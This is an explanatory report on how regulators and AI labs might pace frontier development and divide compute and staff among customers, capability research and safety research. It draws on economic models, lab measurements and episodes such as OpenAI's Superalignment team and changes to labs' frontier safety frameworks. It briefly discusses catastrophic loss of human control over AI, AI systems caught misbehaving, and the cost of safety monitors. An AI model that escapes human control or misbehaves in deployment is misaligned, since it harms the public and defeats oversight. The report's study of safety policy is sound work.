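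Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask how a regulator should slow a firm that knows more than the regulator does. In each period, the firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down later. Scaling up reveals how the technology behaves but risks making a harmful technology permanent. Waiting also reveals some dangers, such as side effects that take time to appear, but it delays the benefits. The firm may gain more than society if the technology is good, or lose less if it is bad.

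Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives the regulator a better worst-case outcome than an *adaptive speed limit*. In each period, the regulator caps the technology at the scale it would choose itself with the information it has, and it revises the cap as news arrives. The firm can scale up to the cap without paying a tax, or go slower. It will go slower only if it puts a high value on being able to stop later, and society, which has more to lose, also benefits from that caution. Among the policies with this worst-case guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway.

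The argument so far concerns only learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that time also allows people to make a dangerous technology safe, through safety research or new laws, and they assume this is harder once the technology is in large-scale use. The speed limit remains the best policy, and waiting is now valuable for both reasons. The result doesn't establish what the limit should be, and the model has a single firm, so it leaves out races between firms. The speed limit also requires a regulator that can see how far the firm has gone and stop it there.

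Bostrom (2026) finds that, under many of the assumptions he tries, developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He considers the interests of people who are already alive, for whom slow progress is also dangerous, since many of them will die of things that a superintelligence might cure. A late pause lets safety researchers use the best models and study the real system. However, it relies on developers stopping when they have the most to lose by stopping, and Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

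### Predictions about the timing of safety work

If labs time safety work as the rule implies, cheap work and work that serves the product should come first. In the $90 million example, a lab that bears a tenth of the harm would delay the project. Whichever hazard rate is right, it would start at once if the work also earned it between $8 million and $8.5 million a year from customers until AGI arrived. A filter that lets a company sell to banks can easily earn that much, but research on the goals of future systems probably can't.

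Costly work with no commercial use should wait for warning signs, such as a failed safety test, that make the danger look more likely or closer. Liability and customers' demands should bring it forward, because they make the lab bear more of the harm. If a lab's share of the harm rose from a tenth to a half, the social benefit needed to make it act would fall from 57 to 11 times the cost in the slow case, and from 22 to 4 times in the fast case. A lab whose timeline shortens should move people from slow projects to quick ones.

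Two simpler accounts lead to different predictions. A lab may give safety a fixed share of its budget out of habit or as a compromise between departments. Or it may do safety work to protect its reputation with customers, staff and governments.

| Event | Timing rule | Fixed budget | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A project would also improve a product | It starts earlier | No change in total spending | It starts earlier if outsiders will notice |
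| The lab privately finds a warning sign | Spending on that danger rises | Staff move from other safety work | Little changes until the news gets out |
| The lab becomes liable for more harm | Costly work starts earlier | No change | Visible work increases |
| The lab expects AGI sooner | Quick projects replace slow ones | No change | No change unless the public is worried too |
| Revenue doubles and nothing else changes | No change | Safety spending doubles | Safety spending rises if the lab attracts more attention |

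A warning that stays inside the company is the most useful of these events for distinguishing the accounts, because each implies a different response to it. It is also the hardest to observe, since outsiders usually hear of it only if the lab publishes it. Liability is easier to study because a new law takes effect on a known date and often covers only some developers or harms. Researchers can then compare safety work on the harms the law covers with work on those it doesn't. If a lab increases its unpublicised work on the covered harms alone, neither habit nor reputation explains the increase well.

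## How would computing power be best divided among customers, capability research and safety?

A lab can take chips for a safety project from customers or from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan works out how a regulator should divide one lab's compute to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, given a limit on how much customers may lose.

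### The model

The model covers the same *takeoff period* as Gan's model of competing labs, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts. Over that period, capability *F* rises from 0 to 1. The lab's stock of compute, *K*, doubles every six months whatever the lab does. The lab gives a share *x* of it to capability research, *s* to safety research and *i* to customers, so

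*x* + *s* + *i* = 1.

Capability grows at the pace

d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^*ε*.

Progress depends on the compute used for capability research, *xK*, and on how much the current model speeds up that research, *φ*(*F*). Gan assumes that this speedup grows tenfold over the period and that *ε* is 0.5, so a lab must quadruple its research compute to double its pace. A lab that cut its research share from 50 to 25 percent would finish in month 22 instead of month 18. The delay is short partly because the lab keeps getting more chips.

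Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *σ* × *y*(*s*), where *y*(*s*) = ½ + ½√(*s*/0.05).

Here *σ* is the productivity of safety research, and *y* measures how much faster the lab learns when it gives safety more than the starting 5 percent share. Half of the learning at that starting share needs no dedicated compute, for example because the lab can study the models its customers already use. The other half depends on dedicated compute, with diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

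The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard rate is

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*).

The term *h*(*F*) is the danger of each month spent with a model of a given capability, and *k*(*F*) is the danger of each advance to a more capable one. Every 0.69 added to safety knowledge, *S*, halves both. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the total hazard over the whole period. Slower research exposes the world to each model for longer, but gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most capable models arrive.

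The value customers get is the quality of the model multiplied by the square root of their compute, and quality rises tenfold over the period. The regulator chooses the shares of compute that minimise *H*, subject to a limit on lost services and a rule that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline represents a rival that could overtake the lab.

### Where the numbers come from

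The 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent risk again come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. It also supposes that capping each company's risk, as judged by outside assessors, could lower the total to about 40 percent. The group gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment is.

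Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan estimates it by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would produce the 40 percent figure, although the forecasters had a different policy in mind. On this assumption, a month of safety research at the starting share of 5 percent removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Gan also assumes that 5 percent share, along with starting shares of 50 percent for capability research and 45 percent for customers. Three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability scale, which the lab crosses in the last three months.

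### Early safety work

In the main comparison, customers may lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during takeoff, or about two months' worth. All the plans in the table keep capability research at 50 percent, and the last three cause customers the same loss.

| Plan | Safety share | Customer share | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shares throughout | 5 percent | 45 percent | 75 percent |
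| Constant increase in safety | 14.8 percent | 35.2 percent | 58 percent |
| One change, after about 12 months | 25.8 percent, then 5 percent | 24.2 percent, then 45 percent | 52 percent |
| Twelve stages | Over a third, falling to 5 percent | Rising to 45 percent | 51 percent |

In the constant plan, the lab almost triples its safety compute but learns only 36 percent faster. The plan with one change works better because the lab has all its extra knowledge by month 12, when 88 percent of the danger at full speed is still to come. By then the extra knowledge has cut the danger by almost half, compared with about 30 percent under the constant plan.

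Safety work also takes less from customers when it is done early, because the lab has few chips and its models are relatively weak. By month 15, customers lose about four times as much when one percentage point of compute is taken from them, while safety knowledge still protects against three quarters of the original danger. Up to that point, most of the case for early safety work is therefore that customers would lose more if it were done later.

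That cost difference depends on the model's assumption that learning depends on safety's share of the chips rather than their number. Under this assumption, 5 percent of a stock eight times as large produces no more knowledge per month. If the half of safety research that uses compute instead grew with the square root of the number of chips, compute growth would no longer favour early work, but the danger still ahead and the improving quality of service would.

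Safety research might become more productive as AI improves. For the ratio of safety compute to customer compute to rise over time, the growth rate of *σ* must exceed

*λ*/*A* + (*G*/2 − *r*) + (*μ*/2) × d*F*/d*t*.

Here *A* is the danger still ahead, *G* is the growth rate of compute, *r* is the discount rate and *μ* measures the improvement in service quality. The middle term alone is 5.5 percent a month. On the full-speed path, the whole expression is about 7 percent a month at the start and 14 percent after a year. In the earlier timing example, the cost of safety work halved every year, which corresponds to productivity growth of only 5.8 percent a month. To reverse the result, productivity would also have to rise more than 3.16-fold over the takeoff period, so even a tripling would not be enough.

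### Who should give up the compute?

Moving compute from customers to safety doesn't delay better models, but each percentage point moved from capability research delays the end of takeoff by about 0.11 months. That delay gives safety knowledge longer to build up, so at the shares in the constant plan, a point taken from research reduces danger 25 percent more than a point taken from customers.

But customers also lose when research slows down, because they wait longer for better models and perhaps for more compute. Once takeoff ends, the lab no longer needs chips for capability research. If all of those chips can serve customers, the customer share of compute rises to 95 percent. Taking a percentage point of compute from research then hurts customers 68 percent more than taking it from them directly, so customers should give up the compute. If none of the freed chips can serve customers,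 taking the point from research hurts them 6 percent less, and research should contribute too. The two sources are equally good when customers can use 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after takeoff.

The answer also depends on capability research's initial share of compute. When that share is above about 64 percent, taking a percentage point from research sacrifices less than taking one from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip. A point is a smaller fraction of a large research share, so losing it causes less delay, and it is a larger fraction of what customers have left. When research's share is below 42 percent, taking the point from customers sacrifices less, even if they could never use the freed chips.

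Real labs' research shares have been both above and below 64 percent. Gan concludes from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that extra computing power for safety should come from capability research, although computing power used for free users and office work may put the company's actual research share below 64 percent.

When customers have already given up more computing power, it also becomes better to take any further amount from capability research, because each additional percentage point taken from customers does more harm. The next table shows the risk that remains under three budgets. "Timed" plans can change how computing power is divided in up to twelve stages.

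| Services customers may lose | Constant plan, customers only | Timed plan, customers only | Timed plan, research too, if customers can use all freed chips | Timed plan, research too, if they can use none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 percent | 58 percent | 51 percent | 51 percent | 50 percent |
| 34.5 percent | 41 percent | 36 percent | 34 percent | 28 percent |
| 69.1 percent | 31 percent | 30 percent | 21 percent | 15 percent |

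With the two larger budgets, the best plans slow capability research mostly at the start. Slowing early gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before every later advance, and the extra exposure comes while models are still fairly safe.

The square root is an assumption about how much customers value additional compute, and it affects the answer a lot. If their benefit levelled off faster, as the fourth root of quality times compute, research should give up compute even when customers could use every freed chip. Short-run estimates of how demand for AI responds to price suggest that the benefit levels off even faster than that, although customers may respond more over several years. The assumed 75 percent risk doesn't affect whether customers or research should give up compute. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent, the break-even point would be the same, and the twelve-stage plan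 would lower the risk to 14 percent.

### What is worth knowing in advance

A regulator may have to set the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan tests 13 possibilities, such as safety research being a quarter as productive as assumed, or half of the knowledge becoming useless for the most capable models. The regulator chooses one constant plan for all 13, and Gan compares it with the best constant plan for each.

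If safety research doesn't also advance capability, the chosen plan is never more than 0.15 percentage points riskier than the best one under the 11.5 percent budget. Low productivity makes every plan worse but barely changes which plan is best, so there would be little reason to measure productivity before adopting the chosen plan.

The regulator does gain by knowing whether safety research also speeds up capability. If it does, customers get better models sooner, which leaves room in the budget for more safety research. A regulator that didn't know this could choose a plan 5.9 points riskier than the best one. But this is hard to find out because much research serves both purposes. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring labs to publish the code and results from their safety compute. A lab that used this compute for capability research would then be paying for findings it had to share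 with its rivals.

### Promising a limit on danger

Productivity matters far more if a regulator promises to keep the hazard rate below a fixed level. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses the same model to examine when a regulator can keep two promises at once: that the hazard rate will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and that no advance will come more than a year late.

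Using the final model without any safety knowledge would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve the hazard 5.8 times. If the lab used all its compute for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, and all of them would take about 17.2 months. The 18-month takeoff and the permitted year of delay give the lab 30 months. If productivity were below 17.2/30, or 57 percent, of the assumed value, the lab could not keep both promises under any plan.

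This calculation leaves no compute for building the final model. In a workable plan, the lab first spends a year putting all its compute into safety and makes no capability progress. By then it has four times as many chips, so it can follow the original development path, a year late, with 12.5 percent of them instead of 50 percent, and put the rest into safety. The lab keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value. The risk of catastrophe is 8 percent at that level and 2 percent at the assumed productivity.

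Customers get nothing for 30 months, yet over five years they lose only 13 percent of the value of their services. The loss looks small because compute keeps doubling every six months. The lab has about 1,000 times as many chips by the end of the fifth year, so most of the total value comes from services in the later years. If takeoff lasted 36 months instead of 18, the loss would be 43 percent. An actual lab would also need to survive without revenue, so a government or very patient investors would have to pay for such a plan.

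Better evidence about productivity would greatly reduce the loss of services from keeping the promises. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed value, the lab could learn for 7.5 months and then give 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of services over five years, though still about half of those in the first two years. The risk of catastrophe would be 8 percent, because the lab would no longer need a margin for lower productivity.

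### Pausing early or late

The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down is most valuable late in takeoff, when going too fast is more dangerous and smarter AI can help with alignment. It therefore objects to fixed compute shares, because most of the delay they create comes while AI is still relatively weak. Gan tests this by varying the timing of a 12-month pause, during which the lab shifts its capability-research compute to safety. The table shows the remaining risk, from a starting level of 75 percent.

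| Productivity of safety research during takeoff | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 31 percent | 31 percent |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30 percent | 27 percent |

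Waiting helps noticeably only if safety research becomes more productive and early knowledge also loses much of its value. Both are plausible, since methods designed for today's models may not work on very different ones. Even then, the best date is only halfway through takeoff, and a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

A late pause does badly in the model partly because a dangerous AI system remains dangerous while the lab waits. The AI Futures Project proposes that labs withdraw any system caught misbehaving until good protections are in place. If labs could do this reliably, late pauses would be safer than the model implies, although researchers could make less use of the withdrawn system for safety work.

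Slowing down can also raise the risk. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, holding capability research to 7.7 percent of compute throughout takeoff would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would be around for longer. Unlike a fixed share, a risk ceiling slows the lab further when safety research is weak. If safety research were half as productive as assumed and the risk at full speed were still 75 percent, one version of the ceiling would delay development by 25 months and raise the risk to about 82 percent.

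### Why a lab might start later

The regulator in the allocation model has a fixed budget of customer services and uses all of it. The model shows when to use that budget, but not whether the safety gained is worth the services used, which is the question behind the option to wait. Most of the plans can be adjusted as capability rises, but not in response to new evidence about how well safety methods work. The result therefore supports doing planned safety work early, but it gives little indication of how much a lab would gain from being able to change its plans.

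The lab in the model has no aims of its own, but a real lab would count lost revenue and would also lose its business in a catastrophe. Suppose three labs each cause a third of the danger, and one adopts the constant plan while the others carry on as before and learn nothing from its safety research. The total risk falls from 75 to about 70 percent, compared with the 58 percent that all three could achieve together. The lab's chance of survival rises from 25 to about 30 percent, so if it believed these numbers, it would have a strong selfish reason to act.

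If the lab instead thought the full-speed risk was 5 percent, acting alone would lower it only to 4.4 percent, which would raise the expected value of its future business by about 0.65 percent. The plan would reduce the value of its services over five years by about 0.37 percent, so if revenue fell in proportion, the lab would gain slightly. It would lose overall if its customers' temporary shortage of compute also drove away more than about 0.3 percent of its later business, which could easily happen because of competition.

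The model also assumes that compute keeps doubling even when the lab serves fewer customers. But a lab that buys chips with its revenue would then have fewer of them later, including for safety research. Such a lab gives up more by doing safety work early than the regulator in the model does, especially if lenders and investors judge the lab by its sales.

The regulator would give safety a large share of compute early in takeoff and then reduce it. A lab that waited until research took fewer resources or warnings were clearer would start with a small share and raise it later. But a rising share would not prove that a lab was deferring safety work for selfish reasons, since the regulator might choose the same pattern if AI made safety research more productive quickly enough.

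## How much staff and computing power goes to safety?

The lab in Gan's allocation model starts by using 5 percent of its compute for safety research. Real labs rarely publish this figure, and the few available measures are hard to compare because they count different things and divide them by different totals.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on September 17, 2026, days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. It covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Compute is included because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

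Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute for safety research between July 13 and July 20, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Safety's share was about 12 percent in the research that AI carried out, so it must have been lower than 6 percent in the rest. If AI-run research took a quarter of the compute, for example, safety got 4 percent of the remainder.

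Anthropic calls the 6 percent figure conservative because it leaves out work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers, the filters that check for misuse. The company adds that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the percentage does not measure its whole safety effort. The figure comes from a prototype measurement covering one week. Labs have no common method yet, and nobody outside Anthropic has verified the figure.

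The 6 percent is also a share of research compute, whereas Gan's 5 percent is a share of all compute. The lab in the model uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research and 5 percent for safety, so safety gets 9 percent of its research compute, about one and a half times Anthropic's measured share. If the lab divided that 55 percent as Anthropic did that week, safety would get 3.3 percent of its total compute.

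### Counting people

The March 2026 Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) gave a rough estimate of how many people work on safety at four AI companies. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, roughly 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked on safety full-time, or about 3.4 percent. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves around 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

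The 11,000 includes salespeople, lawyers and product engineers. If a fifth of them did research, the 373 would be 17 percent of researchers. Sales was the largest category of job openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic that month, so safety's share of all employees could easily fall even if no one left a safety team.

Mentat objects that the count never defines safety work, and a change at Google suggests how much the definition matters. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people was leaving DeepMind for the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. That is more than half of the 170. A count that had included the team as DeepMind safety staff would drop steeply in September, even if the same people kept doing the same work. The drop would still be informative,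 because people inside the company were concerned that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

A full-time count also misses people who divide their time between safety and other work. If 50 people at a lab work only on safety and another 200 spend a quarter of their time on it, the lab has the equivalent of 100 full-time safety staff, twice the full-time count. Outsiders who estimate team sizes from published research have the same problem.

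### Counting publications

Publication counts are hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, sorted the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, all from before 2026, into safety, capabilities and other work. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell sharply at Anthropic. Because there were so few titles, the margins of error for the three companies overlapped or nearly overlapped.

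The fall in Anthropic's share may not be real. The count included the company's main research page but missed its separate alignment blog, the only place many of its safety posts appear. Those posts include work on lie detection and a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI. Google DeepMind's share is hard to compare with the others because its index contains a lot of scientific work unrelated to large language models.

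Even a complete list of a lab's publications would overstate the share of its research that goes to safety, since labs keep most of their research on better models secret. Suppose that a tenth of a lab's research is on safety, and that it publishes 80 percent of its safety research and 10 percent of the rest. Safety then makes up 47 percent of its publications. If the lab starts publishing 20 percent of the rest, perhaps to advertise its products, the figure falls to 31 percent even though its researchers are doing the same work. Publication counts and changes in them are therefore poor guides to how a lab divides its effort.

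### Where does safety work end?

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute, which requires a definition of capability research. The paper counts any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Otherwise, a company that had promised to slow down could relabel much of its ordinary research as safety research. This definition suits the paper's purpose, but like Anthropic's rule, it leaves a lot of work that makes models safer out of the safety count.

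Their sample disclosure, for an imaginary company, gives 64 percent of compute to capability research, 4 percent to other research and 4 percent to misuse filters. Most of the remainder serves customers or sits idle. The table counts "other research" as safety research, and its last row adds the assumption that a tenth of the capability research also makes models safer.

| What counts as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
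|---|---|---|
| Research that does not improve capabilities | All compute | 4 percent |
| Research that does not improve capabilities | Research compute | 6 percent |
| The same research and misuse filters | All compute | 8 percent |
| The same research, misuse filters and a tenth of capability research | Research compute and filters | 20 percent |

So a critic could report 4 percent and the company 20 percent for the same chips. The largest increase comes from counting research with two purposes, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably. Tests of a model's abilities also have two purposes, because a lab can use the results to decide whether a release is safe or what to improve next. Security against thieves and hackers protects the public from stolen models, but any company with valuable secrets would pay for some of it.

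A lab has to keep running filters and monitors after its researchers have built them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute used by whatever it covers. This figure is relative to the monitored work, so it isn't comparable to Anthropic's safety share. Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute and uses 6 of them for safety. If 40 units need monitoring, the monitors use another 8. Counting those 8 units as safety raises the safety share from 6 to 13 percent, although the lab does no additional research.

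A broad definition of safety work is better for judging how well a lab protects people today, but a narrow one is more useful for judging whether the lab is postponing safety work. A lab has to run its monitors while the models they cover are in use, and it would train a chatbot to follow instructions no matter what the lab thought about AGI. The work it can postpone is mostly research with no immediate use.

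Independent checks might not be precise enough to measure small differences. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, an auditor could confirm the slowdown in their example, where capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent, but could easily miss the whole 4 percent for other research.

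### One team, four shares

Much safety research uses models the lab has already trained. A researcher may spend weeks designing a test, reading a model's outputs or working out how someone might misuse it, and need few chips. Comparing training methods for the next model takes more chips because researchers have to train many trial versions.

Suppose a lab has 4,000 employees, including 500 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety. Each researcher costs $1 million a year. The lab also spends $5 billion a year on research compute, about what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent in 2024. Each safety researcher uses $1.5 million of that compute, and each of the other researchers uses about $12 million.

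| Share of | Safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 500 | 20 percent |
| All employees | 100 | 4,000 | 2.5 percent |
| Research compute | $150 million | $5 billion | 3 percent |
| Research budget, staff and compute | $250 million | $5.5 billion | 4.5 percent |

A newspaper could accurately report that one in five of a lab's researchers works on safety, or that safety gets 3 percent of the same lab's compute. The share of researchers is a better measure of whether the lab has people who understand the risks, while the share of compute better reflects what the lab gives up to study them.

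Some safety work uses many chips and few people. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers. Safety research may also need more chips per person as AI takes over more of it. Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) notes that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research. A lab could then greatly expand its safety work without hiring anyone, and headcounts would not show the increase.

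### How much would be enough?

Gan notes that in 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The 6 percent and 3.4 percent figures are far below that, but neither is a share of a budget, and "ethical use" is broader than Anthropic's definition of safety research.

In the example, a third of the research budget would be $1.83 billion. If all 500 researchers switched to safety but used only the $150 million of compute that the present team uses, safety would get just 12 percent of the budget. To reach a third, the lab would also have to move almost $1.2 billion of compute to safety. Because chips take up most of the budget, a target stated in money is mainly a target for compute. Meeting it could be wasteful if safety researchers had no good use for that many chips.

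In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones weighs spending on safety against everything else that people could consume, so the answer does not depend on the size of a lab's research budget. Jones also asks whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

Economists often value reductions in the risk of death at around $10 million per death avoided on average. One percent of US output is about $900 per person a year, or $9,000 over ten years. In this rough, illustrative calculation, spending that much on AI safety would be worthwhile if it lowered everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by at least 0.09 percentage points.

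One percent of US output is about $300 billion a year, almost nine times OpenAI's total costs in 2025. No lab could provide that much by reallocating its own chips, which is one reason to consider a tax. Nobody knows whether the money would achieve the required 0.09 points, though that may look modest to someone who takes the risk seriously. The first few billion dollars might achieve far more than the last, and there may not be enough trained researchers to spend the money well.

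### Low shares and deferral

A lab defers safety work if it could do the work now but plans to do it later. The percentage it gives safety in one week doesn't show whether it is deferring, because that depends on its plans. A lab that gives safety 20 percent may be holding back a much larger programme until better models can run it. If a lab gives safety 6 percent every year until AGI arrives, it is not deferring the work, though it may be neglecting the problem.

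A lab may give safety a low share for other reasons. A lab that bears a tenth of the harm from an accident has less reason to prevent one, however long it waits. Extra compute may also speed up safety research only slightly, as Gan assumes.

Safety compute can also grow quickly while its share stays low. Anthropic's compute cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $760 million a week. If research took 58 percent of that, as in the invented breakdown used earlier, and safety took 6 percent of the research compute, safety compute would cost about $27 million a week, or $1.4 billion a year. This is about a third of what the company spent on all its research compute in 2025. If a lab's compute quadruples in a year, its safety compute grows more than 2.6-fold even if safety's share falls from 6 to 4 percent.

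Anthropic wants to keep publishing its measurements and plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations check them. Checked figures over time would show whether the share going to safety rises as models become more dangerous or safety research becomes cheaper, but outsiders would need to see the projects themselves to learn why. The clearest sign that a lab was putting off safety work would be a safety project it had judged worth doing and had the staff and chips to start, but had scheduled for a later model.

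## What has led labs to raise, cut or postpone safety work?

The timing rule implies that labs start with safety work that is cheap or improves the product, and postpone the rest until a warning sign or greater liability gives them a reason to do it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made several decisions between 2023 and 2026 that are relevant to these predictions, although outsiders rarely know everything a lab knew at the time.

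### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, four months after it released GPT-4, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI forecast that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence and said it had no way to control such a system. No model had yet done serious harm on its own initiative, so the pledge came before the kind of warning sign that a lab following the rule would wait for.

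The OpenAI team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run many copies of it. OpenAI was leaving most of the research to later models, but it funded early work on ways to use those models safely. The need to have these ready in time is the best argument for starting safety work before AGI is close.

OpenAI's 20 percent pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered only compute secured by mid-2023. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute then and set aside 20. If its total grew 2.4 times a year, as its cloud bill did between 2024 and 2025, those 20 units would have been about 8 percent of the total by July 2024 and less than 1 percent by July 2027. The regulator in Gan's allocation model would choose a roughly similar pattern, with a high share that falls over time. But it was unclear from the pledge's wording whether the team would have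 the full amount for all four years or only build up to it.

Half a dozen people familiar with the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the compute OpenAI had pledged. Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the pledge, and the company could give the chips to other researchers at any time. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into its planned four years of work.

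More people left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI in April, estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety there remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, went to Anthropic. Abandoning the project was much harder to reverse than cutting its compute, because OpenAI could have restored the compute in a day but could not easily have reassembled the team.

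The timing rule could justify such a cut if OpenAI had come to expect AGI later or had learned that the research was not working. Neither seems likely, since Kokotajlo believed OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and unprepared for it, and OpenAI let some remaining staff continue similar projects in other teams.

Internal politics explains the sequence better. In November 2023 the board fired Altman and soon rehired him, and three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Kokotajlo told Goldman that people concerned mainly with AGI safety were being marginalized. He was a critic who had already left, but Leike's complaint and the reports about compute are consistent with his account. Epoch AI's estimate that research took almost three quarters of OpenAI's compute in 2024 suggests that the team lost out to capability research at least as much as to "shiny products".

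### OpenAI's safety teams after 2024

OpenAI formed a safety and security committee the same month it dissolved the team. In September 2024 it made the committee an independent board committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with the power to delay a launch. A month later it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team that promoted the company's mission to staff and the public.

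Yet according to Olson's column, about 200 people were working full-time on safety at OpenAI in March 2026. Together with Kokotajlo's count, this suggests that OpenAI closed teams devoted to broad or distant questions while keeping many people on the tests, filters and monitors that its products need. The two counts do not show a twelvefold increase in safety staff, because Olson's covers more kinds of work.

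This fits the prediction that work with a commercial use comes first, but such work overlaps with AGI safety research. Goldman notes that AGI safety researchers had developed some of the most effective ways of controlling existing models, including ways to stop them from writing malware. Even a company interested only in its current products would have had reason to keep some of those researchers.

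### Promises that depend on a threshold

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published promise to add stronger safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of danger. For example, a framework might require filters and better security before the company releases a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. As with a real option, the developer pays for testing now and for the safeguards only if it needs them. An investor can let an option lapse, but a framework is useful to the public only if the developer keeps its promise. The developer can often avoid doing so by rewriting the framework.

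Suppose a lab promises to add safeguards if a model crosses a certain threshold. The safeguards would cost $20 million and prevent $100 million of harm, of which the lab would bear a tenth, so keeping the promise after a crossing would cost the lab a net $10 million. If the lab sees only a 20 percent chance of crossing, the promise costs it $2 million on average, and it may gain more than that in trust from customers and governments. But after the crossing, the lab would do better to rewrite the promise unless doing so would lose it more than $10 million worth of trust.

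The promise is harder to keep if a rival has already released a similar model without safeguards, because criminals can use that model and the lab's own safeguards then prevent less harm. If the lab's safeguards prevent half as much harm, keeping the promise costs it $15 million. All three companies acknowledge this problem in their frameworks.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In May 2025 it applied the policy's stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological, chemical or similar weapons. Days before, it had narrowed the security part of that standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. The policy already said that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to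 stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards were inadequate, arguing that stopping alone while less careful developers continued could leave the world less safe.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework. Three months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology and added safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

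Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. That August, Google took extra precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which had come near a threshold for help with weapons. In September the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some models used only inside the company for AI research.

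The companies added filters against misuse before they were sure that a model had crossed a threshold. They were less willing to keep promises that could have cost them far more, such as stopping training or protecting secrets from their own staff. The timing rule implies this for a lab that bears only part of the harm. Stopping training would also leave a lab with nothing new to sell, whereas filters help it sell models to careful customers.

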